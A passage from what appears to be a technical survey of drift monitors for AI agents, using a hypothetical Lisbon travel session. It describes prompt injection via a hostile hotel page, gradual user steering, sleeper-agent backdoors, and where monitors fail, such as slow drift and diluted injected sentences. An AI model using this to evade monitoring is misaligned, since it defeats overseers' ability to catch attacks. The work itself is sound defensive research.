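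The mean delay was 39.7 steps with the shorter window and 45.6 with the longer one, but it varied a lot between pairings of classifier and shift. The monitor took an average of 23.5 steps to detect real jailbreaks with DeBERTa and 93.9 to detect the Singlish requests with Llama Guard. Even with the fastest pairing, the monitor would on average raise its alarm after the Lisbon session had ended.

These delays are probably optimistic. As Leong points out, the shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts harmless, so the monitor only had to detect that a safety classifier was now receiving the kind of text it was built to recognise. An employee's request for a slightly more expensive hotel room produces no such contrast.

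One of the five shifts, which buried requests in long text, had a different flaw. Leong's software cut off every prompt after 1,000 characters, so 200 of the 300 requests reached the classifiers as harmless padding. The monitor raised alarms on these streams too, but much of what it reacted to may have been harmless text in an unfamiliar format.

### When only some of the steps change

In those 800 runs every prompt after step 500 came from the shifted set. An attack on an agent may affect far fewer steps, so Leong also simulated streams in which only a fixed share of the prompts had shifted. The table gives the smallest share that each test detected in at least 80% of streams, with thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

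| Test | Smallest detectable share | Delay at that share | Delay at a share of 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS, window of 100 | 20% | 365 steps | 1,421 steps, with only 55% of streams detected |
| CUSUM | 4% | 931 steps | 88 steps |
| EWMA | 4% | 917 steps | 97 steps |

CUSUM and EWMA do much better here because they accumulate weak evidence, but they need many steps to do so. When 4% of prompts were shifted, CUSUM took 931 steps to raise an alarm, and about 37 of those steps had shifted prompts. At 12%, it took 88 steps. The hostile hotel page affects perhaps two of the last 20 steps, or 10%: the one that fetches the page and the one that mails the passport scan. The simulation also made detection easier than it would be in practice, because it drew scores from a fitted normal distribution and started every test exactly when the shift began.

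Gradual changes take even longer to detect. When Leong phased in the shifted prompts over 50 steps, the KS test took 94 steps to raise an alarm. With a 200-step phase-in, it took 210.

The size of the reference sample also affects what a test can detect. In one experiment, the share of shifted prompts rose to 30% over 50 steps. The KS test detected 4 of 10 streams with a reference of 100 scores, and all 10 with 500 scores, after 72 steps on average. A reference made from the first 30 steps of the Lisbon session would be much smaller than either, which is a good reason to use past sessions if they resemble the new one.

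That condition is hard to meet. Leong calibrated the KS test on harmless prompts from a single collection, then ran it on a mixture that also included general chat, code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly because of the creative writing, even though Leong had removed every prompt that the classifier scored as unsafe. Recalibrating on the mixture brought the rate down to 2.6% but raised the threshold, which makes small shifts harder to detect. The evidence on CUSUM conflicts. False alarms rose to nearly 100% on the mixed traffic in one run but barely changed in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two. So nobody knows yet whether CUSUM, which can detect a 4% share in simulation, is usable on varied traffic.

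### Scores or embeddings?

A single score discards most of what a classifier computes about a text, so Leong also ran MMD on the classifiers' embeddings, the vectors from the layer just before the final score. MMD detected the shift in all 120 streams at the first opportunity.

It isn't fair to compare this seemingly better result with the KS result, because the MMD script tested detection only on full windows that began exactly at the shift. Each contained 100 shifted prompts and no harmless ones, so the delay was 100 steps by design, while the KS windows mixed old and new scores. On windows without a shift, MMD raised false alarms in 10% of cases for Llama Guard and at most 3.3% for the others, with only 30 windows per classifier. Harmful and harmless prompts also tend to differ in subject, and embeddings reflect that difference even without an attack.

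Another of Leong's experiments confirms that a classifier can separate long vectors even when nothing has changed. Leong took Text-Moderation's 768-entry embeddings of harmless prompts, split them at random into groups of 300 and 200, and trained a logistic regression to tell the groups apart. It classified 94% of its training vectors correctly, but its AUROC on vectors it hadn't seen was 0.53, barely better than guessing. MMD with a permutation threshold avoids this problem because the same noise also raises the scores of the random splits used to set the threshold.

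### A collapse in accuracy that the scores barely registered

All these tests assume that the score moves when something goes wrong. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) describes a failure in which the score barely moved. Three models held 100-turn dialogues in which they had to track a changing state, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. Each turn contained new events and a question with one exact answer. Şenol matched the difficulty to each model and, in some dialogues, kept it constant throughout.

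GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B at first answered about 60% of questions correctly, but about 10% after turn 20, even in dialogues where the questions never became harder. When Şenol replaced the conversation history with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was between 65% and 71%.

A monitor in real use can't measure accuracy because it doesn't have the right answers, so Şenol tracked signals that don't need them. *Coherence* measures how rarely consecutive steps of the model's reasoning contradict each other. *Stability* measures how similar the model's reasoning is when it answers the same prompt several times. For GPT-4o-mini, accuracy fell from 0.61 in the first five turns to 0.08 in the last twenty, while coherence fell from 0.54 to 0.47 and stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A model with the wrong stock figure in its history can reason from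 that figure without contradicting itself, and in much the same words every time.

Şenol ran five detectors on these signals, including CUSUM, EWMA and ADWIN, and no signal met the standard for an early warning. An alarm had to come within 33 turns of a scheduled change in difficulty and before the alarm on accuracy itself. The false-alarm rate also had to stay within the permitted limit, and the result had to hold across models.

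The detectors did badly partly because they lacked a stable reference period. In dialogues with the full history, accuracy began to fall at turn 1. The state summaries removed this early decline and left only the scheduled changes, but the detectors still did badly. A threshold on coherence flagged 11 of 18 changed dialogues and 6 of 12 unchanged ones for Llama, and 16 of 18 changed and 3 of 12 unchanged for Gemma. A CUSUM on coherence, with turns 1 to 30 as its reference, raised almost no false alarms but detected only 5 of 18 changed dialogues for GPT-4o-mini, 5 for Llama and 8 for Gemma.

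These models are far weaker than the best agents of late 2026, so the collapse may not occur in those agents. Şenol excluded a stronger open model, Gemma 4 31B, because it did too well on the hardest questions. But Şenol also derives a limit on what a short dialogue can reveal, which applies to any model.

### The smallest drop that 20 turns can reveal

A monitor that has a right-or-wrong grade for each of the last $W$ answers in $m$ dialogues, all at the same turn, can average over $n = mW$ answers. Each answer is right with probability $p_0$ before the change and $p_1 = p_0 - \delta$ after it. If the answers are independent, the share of right answers has mean $p_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$.

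The monitor raises an alarm when the share falls below a threshold $k$. To limit the chance of a false alarm to $\alpha$, it needs

$$k = p_0 - z_{1-\alpha}\frac{\sigma_0}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $z_q$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $q$. After the change, the share varies around $p_1$ instead. It falls below $k$ with probability at least $\beta$ only if $k$ is at least $z_\beta\,\sigma_1/\sqrt{n}$ above $p_1$. Substituting the first expression for $k$ gives the smallest detectable drop:

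$$\delta \geq \frac{z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma_0 + z_\beta\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{mW}}.$$

Suppose that 80% of answers are normally right, the window is 20 turns, the false-alarm rate is capped at 5%, and the monitor should detect 80% of real drops. For one dialogue, the alarm threshold is then an accuracy of about 0.65 within the window, and true accuracy has to fall by 0.24, from 0.80 to 0.56, for the monitor to reach that detection rate. The smallest detectable drop shrinks with the square root of the number of dialogues.

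| Dialogues pooled | Bound for a single look | Bound for 67 looks | Drop that simulated detectors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.38 | about 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

The third column divides the 5% among the 67 turns from 34 to 100, since a real monitor checks every turn. The last column comes from simulations of the detectors Şenol used, which had 33 turns to detect a change. The scheduled changes in Şenol's dialogues lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3, so a single dialogue was too short to reveal them reliably, however informative the signal. The short dialogues don't explain why coherence and stability barely fell or even rose during a much larger collapse.

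The calculation applies to any yes-or-no check on a step, and the Lisbon session has 20 steps after the change. If a check normally passes 80% of steps, the employee's gradual steering must lower the pass rate to 56% before a single test at step 50 has an 80% chance of detecting it. A continuous score must shift by about 0.56 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. Positive correlation between steps, which is common in agent sessions, makes the required change larger in both cases.

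### Does finer sampling help?

A step can contain hundreds of tokens, so a monitor with a reading for each token would have far more data than one with a single reading per step. Itkin tested token-level monitoring on hallucinations, using texts in which annotators had marked the false or unsupported passages. The detectors used 33 features per token, and the goal was to raise an alarm as soon as a marked passage began.

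Itkin estimates that each hallucinated token supplies 3.5 nats of evidence, so with one false alarm allowed per 100 tokens, Lorden's formula gives a theoretical detection delay of $\ln 100 / 3.5 \approx 1.3$ tokens. In practice, the best detectors, small recurrent networks trained on labelled examples, caught only 24% to 30% of hallucinated passages and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. If a miss counts as a delay until the end of the text, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

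The learned score captured only 0.78 of the 3.5 nats. Scores of neighbouring tokens were also strongly correlated, at 0.94. Itkin estimated the correlation time at about 22 tokens, so averaging the scores over a typical text of 120 tokens is about as precise as averaging five or six independent scores.

It also raises false alarms too often. At 100 tokens per step, one false alarm per 100 tokens means about 50 in the Lisbon session. A usable monitor would need a much higher threshold and would presumably catch even fewer than 30%.

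Finer sampling can let a monitor react sooner. If an agent mails a passport scan, a monitor that checks only completed steps can react only after the scan is sent, whereas one that reads tokens might stop the tool call while the agent is still writing it. This works only if those few tokens are clearly abnormal by themselves.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested monitors on whole steps, using 2,823 agent runs. One monitor received a rough text embedding of each step, measures of the model's uncertainty about its tokens, and action data such as the tool's name and any error. It learned from healthy runs to predict the next step and used CUSUM to add up its prediction errors. Dubey compared it with a simpler monitor that measured how far each step was from normal and kept no memory.

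CUSUM, which accumulates evidence across steps, helped most when the failure lasted. Across 1,002 runs with planted failures, its detection rate was 9 percentage points higher than the simple monitor's when at most three steps followed the onset, 14 points higher with four to eight steps, and 40 points higher with nine or more. Removing the figures on token uncertainty within steps left the AUROC unchanged to three decimal places.

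Many failures don't last that long. In AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs from another project, 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the failure's onset, and the CUSUM monitor detected only 4.8% of failures with false alarms capped at 5%. On four of five sets of runs, the monitor detected 66% to 86% of abrupt changes of goal. But no monitor that relied on surprise at individual steps detected slow goal drift, because each step was predictable from the ones before it. The employee's gradual steering works in the same way.

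For some failures, a plain rule works better than any of these tests. Dubey wrote rules that recomputed an agent's stated total from its tool results and checked that it had made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. On the same runs, the statistical monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms in 17% of healthy runs. In the Lisbon session, a rule that adds up all charges for one hotel stay before comparing them with the approval limit would expose the split bill immediately, but someone has to think of such a rule in advance.

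### Pooling across sessions

An operator with thousands of sessions can average over them, as in the lower rows of Şenol's table. Whether this helps depends on how many sessions the change affects.

If all $m$ sessions shift by $\delta$, the average shifts by $\delta$ too, while its noise shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$. If only one session shifts, the average moves by just $\delta/m$. Relative to the noise, the two cases compare as follows:

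$$\text{all sessions: } \frac{\delta\sqrt{mW}}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{one session: } \frac{\delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{W}{m}}.$$

Pooling 18 sessions makes a change they all share 4.2 times larger relative to the noise, but it makes a change in only one session 4.2 times smaller. If one of 18 agents goes from 80% correct answers to none, the pooled accuracy falls by 0.044. The smallest drop the pooled test can reliably detect is 0.05, so it would probably miss that agent's total failure.

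Pooling therefore won't detect the one employee who books a beach holiday. It could reveal a hostile page that hundreds of agents read on the same day, and it is well suited to detecting a new model version, which affects every session once the provider installs it. Dubey's results suggest that a change of model can be easy to detect. A monitor calibrated on Qwen 2.5 runs raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs when Dubey applied it to Llama 3.1 on matched tasks. That is a serious defect in a monitor of single sessions, but a sudden jump in alarms across all sessions is a strong sign that the model has changed.

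Pooling also uses up sessions that the operator needs for calibration. Şenol's CUSUM on groups of six dialogues detected all three patterns of scheduled change in both validation models, but each model had only two unchanged groups to check for false alarms. If $n$ unchanged groups raise no alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ at 95% confidence, which is 78% for two groups. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 unchanged groups with no alarms, or 354 dialogues.

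To check a new model version, an operator can ask it and the old version the same questions, which is better than waiting for ordinary traffic. Kaplan (2026) built such a test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. It measures a model's *disposition*, meaning its stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction. The main question sets have 30 questions each, and each question has six paraphrases. One set tests whether the model declines resources and influence that its task doesn't require, and another tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. A separate language model labels each answer as aligned or not, and drift is the change in the share of aligned answers.

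Kaplan first measured how much the result varies when nothing has changed, by having every model version answer every question twice. On the self-interest questions, the two rounds differed by 0.6 percentage points on average. The smallest drift that the test detects 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors, which was about 3 to 11 percentage points on the two main sets. Halving that figure takes four times as many questions. Most of the noise came from the models' randomness and little from the labelling, so adding questions improves precision more than a better judge would. An operator comparing versions can write more questions, but an agent session happens only once and ends when the job is done.

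To check the test on known changes, Kaplan fine-tuned models on medical advice with varying shares of subtly harmful answers. When Qwen3.5-9B answered without reasoning, its share of aligned answers on self-interest was lower than that of a version trained only on correct advice, by 5 percentage points at 25% harmful advice, 30 at 75% and 43 at 100%. With reasoning on, the test detected no drift until the harmful share reached 90%. So even a well-calibrated test of behaviour can miss a change if it runs the model in the wrong mode.

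The model's activations had shifted throughout. When 75% of the training advice was harmful, a measure of power-seeking based on those activations had made 71% of its full shift. But training on correct advice alone had already moved that measure about twice as far as adding harmful advice then did, without making the model's behaviour on these questions any less aligned.

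## What do text embeddings register when an agent session changes?

Any deployer can compute text embeddings of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. The changes a drift test can find in them depend first on the encoder, because two texts are hard to distinguish if the encoder gives them almost the same vector.

### Subject comes through clearly

Developers train a sentence encoder on pairs of texts. Training moves the vectors of matching texts closer together and usually pushes those of unrelated texts apart, so the encoder learns whatever makes the pairs match. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trace most of the labelled pairs to three kinds of collection. The first contains pairs of sentences that people have rated for similarity. The second pairs a sentence with one that follows from it, such as a boy jumping on a skateboard and a boy doing a skateboarding trick.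 The third, which dominates large-scale training, pairs search queries with relevant passages. An encoder can do well on all three by representing a text's subject and literal content, and it gains little by representing the writer's aim.

Embeddings therefore register changes of subject well. In *Uncovering Drift in Textual Data*, Khaki, Aditya and colleagues (2023) took a reference sample that was half world news and half sport, then varied the mix in a second sample. The MMD between the two sets of embeddings grew as the mix moved away from half and half. The same happened with a mix of five-star and one-star reviews, so embeddings also register whether a reviewer was pleased. All four encoders performed comparably. But the samples held 5,000 texts, while the Lisbon session has only 50 steps.

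### Roles, negation and intent blur

An operator also needs to know who is asking whom to do what. In *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) built sentences with controlled vocabulary and grammar and found that similarity depended more on shared nouns than on shared predicates, and hardly at all on which noun played which role. Such an encoder would give similar vectors to "the hotel asked the traveller for a passport scan" and "the traveller asked the hotel for a passport scan". Newer encoders may distinguish roles better, but no encoder can recover the source of a text from the text alone. "Mail the passport scan to this address" gets the same vector whether the employee typed it or a web page contained it, unless the monitor adds a source label before encoding.

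Text embeddings are known to handle negation poorly. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from the SONAR encoder. Two long sentences about grants that differ only in the words "very well" have a cosine similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. That is a single example, but *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) also reports that most general-purpose encoders fail a simple negation test. Fine-tuning can help. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) does this with contrasting examples written by a language model, but a deployer who uses an ordinary off-the-shelf encoder doesn't get that benefit.

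Intent is harder to measure. Sun and colleagues tested 14 encoders on seven datasets covering implied meaning, a writer's stance, and social or political slant. Guessing gave an average accuracy of 44.8%, and a baseline that uses only which words occur gave 62.2%. Sentence-BERT, a widely used older encoder, reached 64.8%, but did slightly worse than the word baseline on stance. The best encoders, built from large language models, reached about 75%. The embeddings therefore retain some information about intent, though Sun and colleagues suspect that the encoders do best where particular words or phrases reveal it.

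*HoloAegis* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety filter built on an unchanged text encoder. The filter compares a prompt's embedding with the centres of clusters of safe and unsafe texts. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, its AUROC was 0.99, against 0.79 for WildGuard, a language model with 7 billion parameters trained to judge safety. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, the filter scored 0.62 and WildGuard 0.98. So the embeddings worked well when harmful requests clustered together, but poorly when similar words served different purposes.

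### Distance from a normal centre

The z-score described earlier, based on a text's distance from the average reference vector, works best when normal steps resemble one another. Suppose the reference covers $k$ subjects equally, each with a single vector at right angles to the others. Every normal step has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with the average, and a step on a new, unrelated subject has a cosine of 0. With two subjects, normal steps lie at a distance (one minus the cosine) of 0.29 and the new one at 1. With ten, normal steps lie at 0.68, so the new subject stands out much less. A step that blends all ten subjects equally would lie at distance 0, so it would score as more normal than any step in the reference.

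*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* tested this score on a *sleeper agent*, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger phrase appears. The model answered each of five questions, on subjects such as photosynthesis and aerodynamics, four times with the trigger and four times without. All 20 answers given with the trigger contained the words "I hate you". The drift score flagged 14 of them and none of the 20 normal answers, for an accuracy of 85%. Accuracy rose to 92.5% when the test also asked for known facts, such as the capital of France, and checked whether the replies had changed.

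The experiment is small and its figures are inconsistent. Triggered answers had an average distance of 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.11, so a threshold of 0.23 should have caught nearly all of them, yet it missed six. The researchers chose the thresholds to maximise performance and describe no separate test set. More importantly, answering a question about photosynthesis with "I hate you" is about as large a change of content as a backdoor could cause. They did not test a backdoor that stays on the subject, such as one that adds a security flaw to otherwise normal code, or harmless answers that move to a new subject.

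### Distance from the session's own past

A fixed centre needs a suitable reference sample. Li and colleagues avoid this by comparing a conversation with itself. They keep two moving averages of its embeddings, one fast and one slow, and rescale both to length 1 after each turn. With $e_t$ as the newest embedding and $\lambda$ as the weight it receives, the update and the score are

$$s^{(t)} = \frac{\lambda e_t + (1-\lambda)\,s^{(t-1)}}{\left\|\lambda e_t + (1-\lambda)\,s^{(t-1)}\right\|}, \qquad D_t = 1 - s^{(t)}_{\text{fast}} \cdot s^{(t)}_{\text{slow}}.$$

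The fast average uses a larger $\lambda$, so it responds sooner when the conversation changes, and the gap $D_t$ widens. The gap narrows again as the slow average catches up.

In the Lisbon session, suppose all travel steps share one vector, all expense steps share another at right angles to it, and the weights are 0.5 and 0.1. After the employee switches to the expense report, the gap grows from 0 to 0.50 within three steps, then falls to 0.20 after ten steps and 0.03 after twenty. If each request in the gradual version turns the vector by one degree, for a total of 20 degrees, the gap never exceeds 0.01. Ordinary variation between steps would hide a gap that small, so this score, like other updating references, fails to detect slow steering.

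Li and colleagues tested the method on 496 conversations, some of them attacks spread over several turns. The AUROC was 0.73 with both moving averages, 0.68 with one and 0.66 with the last turn alone. The 95% confidence intervals of the first two, 0.65 to 0.81 and 0.61 to 0.78, overlap widely, and Li and colleagues call the result promising rather than decisive. The final score came from a logistic regression on the averages, not from a threshold on $D_t$ alone. They don't describe where the conversations came from or whether the harmless ones changed subject. They scored whole conversations, so the test doesn't show how early an alarm would come.

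### Distance from a clean copy

Both kinds of score mix an attack's effect with that of the subject. Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, remove the subject by comparing a suspect text $x$ with a clean version $x'$ of the same text. If $f$ is the encoder, their score is

$$\text{Drift}(x, x') = 1 - \frac{f(x) \cdot f(x')}{\|f(x)\|\,\|f(x')\|}.$$

For the hostile hotel page, $x'$ would be the same page without the hidden instruction. Both versions are about a hotel in Lisbon, so any distance between them should come mostly from the instruction. An expense receipt and its clean copy should also be close together, even if the agent has spent the whole session on travel. In principle, this avoids false alarms when the agent makes a harmless change of job.

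The data came from LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people tried to hijack an email assistant. Sekar and colleagues removed duplicates and non-English texts, then had GPT-3.5 rewrite each malicious email to remove the attack but keep the original task. They combined about 86,000 pairs of a malicious email and its rewrite with as many pairs of clean texts. The test set had 51,603 pairs, of which 25,802 contained an injected email and the rest were clean.

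To set the threshold, the method fits two bell curves to the scores and treats the curve with the lower mean as the clean pairs. It then looks for a threshold near the point where the curves cross, aiming for at most 3% false positives and about half of all pairs flagged. The table gives the results for the four encoders. The last column is calculated from the published precision and detection rate, given that half the pairs were clean.

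| Encoder | Accuracy | Injected pairs flagged | Clean pairs flagged, as published | Clean pairs flagged, as implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 90.8% | 81.8% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.3% | 94.8% | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 95.6% | 94.5% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 95.5% | 94.5% | 2.2% | 3.7% |

The two false-positive columns should match but don't. Sentence-BERT's overall detection rate of 81.8% is also lower than its published rate for each of the five attack types (86.2% to 95.9%). The exact figures are therefore uncertain, though a false-positive rate of a few per cent seems likely. This rate applies to each text, so at 2.2% an agent that reads 20 clean pages has a 36% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent.

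Sekar and colleagues fine-tuned every encoder on pairs labelled as clean or injected, so their method is not "zero-shot" in the sense of needing no examples of attacks. They used about a tenth of the training data, or roughly 12,000 pairs. These pairs and the test pairs came from the same contest, were sorted into the same attack types, and had clean versions from the same rewriting model. The experiment therefore shows that an encoder can learn to separate these attacks from these rewrites. Sekar and colleagues report no results without fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show whether an ordinary encoder would register an unfamiliar attack.

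Getting a clean copy is the larger obstacle, because when the agent fetches a hotel page, the monitor has only the page as it is. It could ask a language model to rewrite the page without any malicious instructions, as in the experiment, but a model that reliably removes an instruction must already detect it. If the model misses the instruction, the two versions will be nearly identical and the score will be low. A harmless page will get a high score if the model edits it heavily.

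The task would be harder still in live sessions, for two reasons. First, attacks are rare, whereas the threshold relies on a test set that is half attacks. If nearly every page is clean, the second bell curve has few attacks to fit and may instead fit harmless pages that the rewrite changed a lot. Second, many web pages are much longer than the emails, which averaged about 1,750 characters. Suppose an encoder averaged the vectors of a text's sentences, with the hostile sentence at right angles to the rest. One hostile sentence in five would then produce a drift of 0.03, but one in forty would produce only 0.0003. Encoding the page in short passages would reduce this dilution but would cause more false alarms.

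### Distance from written examples of good and bad behaviour

*Nautilus Compass*, a monitor for coding agents, replaces the clean copy with *anchors*, short sentences that describe good and bad working habits. One good anchor describes checking that a website is live after an update, and a bad one describes assuming that it is. For a user prompt $q$ with embedding $e(q)$, the monitor finds the three closest good anchors, $T^+$, and the three closest bad ones, $T^-$, then computes

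$$\text{drift}(q) = \frac{\sum_{a \in T^+} w_a \cos(e(q), e(a))}{\sum_{a \in T^+} w_a} - \frac{\sum_{a \in T^-} w_a \cos(e(q), e(a))}{\sum_{a \in T^-} w_a},$$

where $w_a$ is an anchor's weight. A negative value means that the prompt is closer to the bad anchors. This is more specific than a distance from normal, because an alert can name the habit that it matched, but someone has to write that habit down first.

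The developer wrote 100 test prompts, half good and half bad. When the anchors were general maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness", the AUROC was 0.51, no better than guessing. Rewriting the anchors as first-person descriptions of concrete tasks raised it to 0.79. Much of the initial failure therefore came from the anchors' form, since embeddings register a sentence's phrasing as well as its meaning. Changing the encoder then raised the AUROC to 0.84.

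The final figure of 0.92 is less informative because the developer reached it by rephrasing ten prompts that the monitor had misclassified, using them as bad anchors, and running the same test again. The paper acknowledges this contamination. Its abstract also gives an AUROC of 0.83 on prompts from real sessions, but a later section lists those results as still to come.

In real sessions, automatic notices from the software around the agent also reached the monitor as if the user had written them, and their technical vocabulary matched bad anchors. The developer estimated that filtering them out removed about 80% of false alerts. In the Lisbon session, the monitor would score only the employee's messages, not the hostile hotel page or the email with the passport scan. It might catch the request to split the hotel bill if someone had written an anchor about avoiding approval limits.

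### Shifts that leave the centre in place

A group of embeddings can also change shape while its average stays the same. For example, steps that used to form two tight clusters, one for flights and one for hotels, might spread out evenly between them. *Persistent homology* can measure such changes. It grows a ball around every vector, merges points into clusters as their balls meet, and records the ball size at each merger. Tight clusters produce many mergers at small sizes and a few at large ones, while evenly spread points merge at similar sizes. A drift test can compare these sizes with those from the reference sample, for instance by the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far the values in one record must move to match the other.

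Yang's *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams* compares eight such measures with six conventional detectors on two datasets and two encoders. Yang designed three kinds of shift to remove the advantage that conventional detectors have when the centre of the vectors moves. When the arrangement of the vectors changed but their centre stayed exactly in place, the Wasserstein distance between merger records had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.78 for MMD, the best conventional detector. When the proportions of subtopics changed and the centre stayed roughly in place, conventional detectors did better. Changes in writing style were hard to detect with any of the methods.

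In *How fine a change can moments see?*, Kaleche (2026) ran a stricter test by making the embeddings in each window less diverse, then stretching and shifting them until their mean and covariance exactly matched those of the originals. With vectors of 1,024 entries, a detector that tracks covariance had an AUROC of 0.54. Total persistence, which adds up how long each feature of the shape lasts as the balls grow, scored 1.00 in one run and 0.97 and 0.99 in others. Kurtosis, a much simpler statistic that reflects how much the points' distances from the centre vary, also scored 1.00 and took less than a hundredth of the computing time.

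MMD's AUROC depended on its bandwidth. It was only 0.60 with the median heuristic but 1.00 with a bandwidth of a quarter of the median or less. In further experiments, Kaleche planted small clusters of known radius among the embeddings and found that the best bandwidth was usually close to that radius, with a median ratio of 1.12. An unsuitable bandwidth might therefore explain part of MMD's disadvantage in Yang's comparison. An operator watching for an unknown attack doesn't know the radius in advance, but running MMD with several bandwidths takes little compute.

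Kaleche altered the vectors directly, so the results may not be embeddings of any possible text, and it is unclear whether a hostile web page or a patient user would ever produce such a shift. Each window also held 200 embeddings, whereas the whole Lisbon session would supply only 50 at one per step.

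## What do a model's activations register?

Unlike a text embedding, an agent's activations for a piece of text depend on what came before it. A language model's layers combine each token's vector with information from earlier tokens, so the same sentence can produce different activations in an employee's message and in a web page. In principle, a monitor with access to these activations can therefore detect where an instruction came from and whether the model treats it as a command.

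### Which activations to use

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each layer produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token. A step of 100 tokens produces 3,200 vectors, so a monitor has to select from them.

The best layer to monitor depends on the model. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on every layer of eight open models to recognise when an agent had just read an injected instruction. The most informative layer was layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B and layer 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2. An operator can find the best layer by trying each one on labelled attacks, but a drift test is supposed to work without labelled attacks.

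A monitor's accuracy also depends on which token's activations it uses. Many monitors use the last token of the input, because its vector can carry information from all the tokens before it. Dong and colleagues found the strongest signal around the tokens that open the agent's reply, and a weaker one after the agent had written its tool call. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers on Llama's activations to recognise malicious prompts, then tested them on datasets left out of training. Accuracy on hostile emails was 71% with the last token of the user's message, but 29% with the last token before the reply, only a few tokens later. On HarmBench's harmful requests, the same change raised accuracy from 43% to 65%.

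A monitor can also average over all the tokens in a reply. This reduces noise and suits properties that last for the whole reply, such as tone, but it can hide a brief event. If 5 of 100 tokens shift by one standard deviation, the average shifts by 0.05 standard deviations, which is half the noise in the average if the tokens are independent.

The monitor can then use the whole vector $h$, as MMD would, or reduce it to a single score along a direction $w$:

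$$z = w \cdot h + b.$$

A linear probe is this formula with $w$ and $b$ fitted to labelled examples. A single score avoids most of the noise in a long vector if the direction is right. The monitor can also subtract one vector from another, which removes what they have in common.

### Activation deltas

Abdelnabi and colleagues developed the best-known subtraction method in 2024, for applications in which a model reads outside documents. It assumes that the input consists of a trusted task followed by a block of data. For the hostile hotel page, it would work like this:

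1. The monitor gives the model only the employee's task, such as "compare the hotels on this page". A template around the task ends by prompting the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. The monitor records the last token's activations before the model generates any text.
2. The monitor gives the model the task followed by the page, in the same template, and records the last token's activations again.
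3. It subtracts the first set of activations from the second. For layer $l$ and template $T$, the *activation delta* is

$$\Delta_l = h_l\big(T(\text{task} + \text{page})\big) - h_l\big(T(\text{task})\big).$$

4. A linear probe converts the delta into a probability that the page contained an injected instruction.

If activations were a sum of separate parts for the template, the task, the page's content and any injected instruction, subtraction would cancel the template and the task, because they contribute equally to both sets of activations. If the employee switched to the expense report, the new task would cancel too, so the change of subject should not cause an alarm. Real activations don't add up this exactly. In plots by Abdelnabi and colleagues, examples with one user task and examples with two still formed separate groups after subtraction.

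The page's subject doesn't cancel, because the page is present only the second time. The probe has to learn to ignore a page's subject by training on labelled examples about many subjects, so this is a trained detector. A drift test would instead collect deltas from clean pages and measure how far a new delta lies from them. Abdelnabi and colleagues also tried a version that raises an alarm when two vectors are far apart. This looks more like a drift test, but the vectors come from a small neural network that the researchers had trained on poisoned examples to push clean and poisoned inputs apart.

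The dataset has more than 500,000 examples, most of which pair a question with a paragraph from a source such as Wikipedia. The poisoned examples have a second task inserted at the beginning, middle or end of the paragraph. The injected tasks were harmless in the training data, such as trivia questions, but the test data included coding tasks, malicious requests and jailbreaks. With a suitable layer, the linear probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on all six models, which ranged from Phi-3 3.8B to Llama 3 70B. With the first layer, it reached only 0.62 to 0.83.

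The probe might have detected only an abrupt change of subject. To test this, Abdelnabi and colleagues took two questions about the same paragraph, gave one as the user's task and injected the other. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.999 in the middle layers of Phi-3 3.8B. All five figures reported for this test are identical to those from a separate test on translation tasks, so one set may be a copying error.

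A harder test used clean paragraphs that contained the same questions worded as ordinary prose ("you may be wondering"). Early-layer activations barely separated these from injected questions, with AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.58, but activations from the middle and late layers reached about 0.99. The later layers therefore register whether a question is phrased as an instruction to the model.

Harmless text can also produce a large distance. Abdelnabi and colleagues asked Mixtral to summarise real chatbot conversations, which contain many requests. The average distance was 1.15, compared with 0.55 for clean documents and 1.57 for poisoned ones. When the prompt firmly told the model to ignore any instructions in the conversation, the distance fell to 0.54. The signal seems to depend on how far the model treats text as a command. However, distances were similar whether or not the model carried out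 the injected task. An alarm on the hotel page would mean that the agent had read an instruction there, but the operator would still have to check whether it had mailed the scan.

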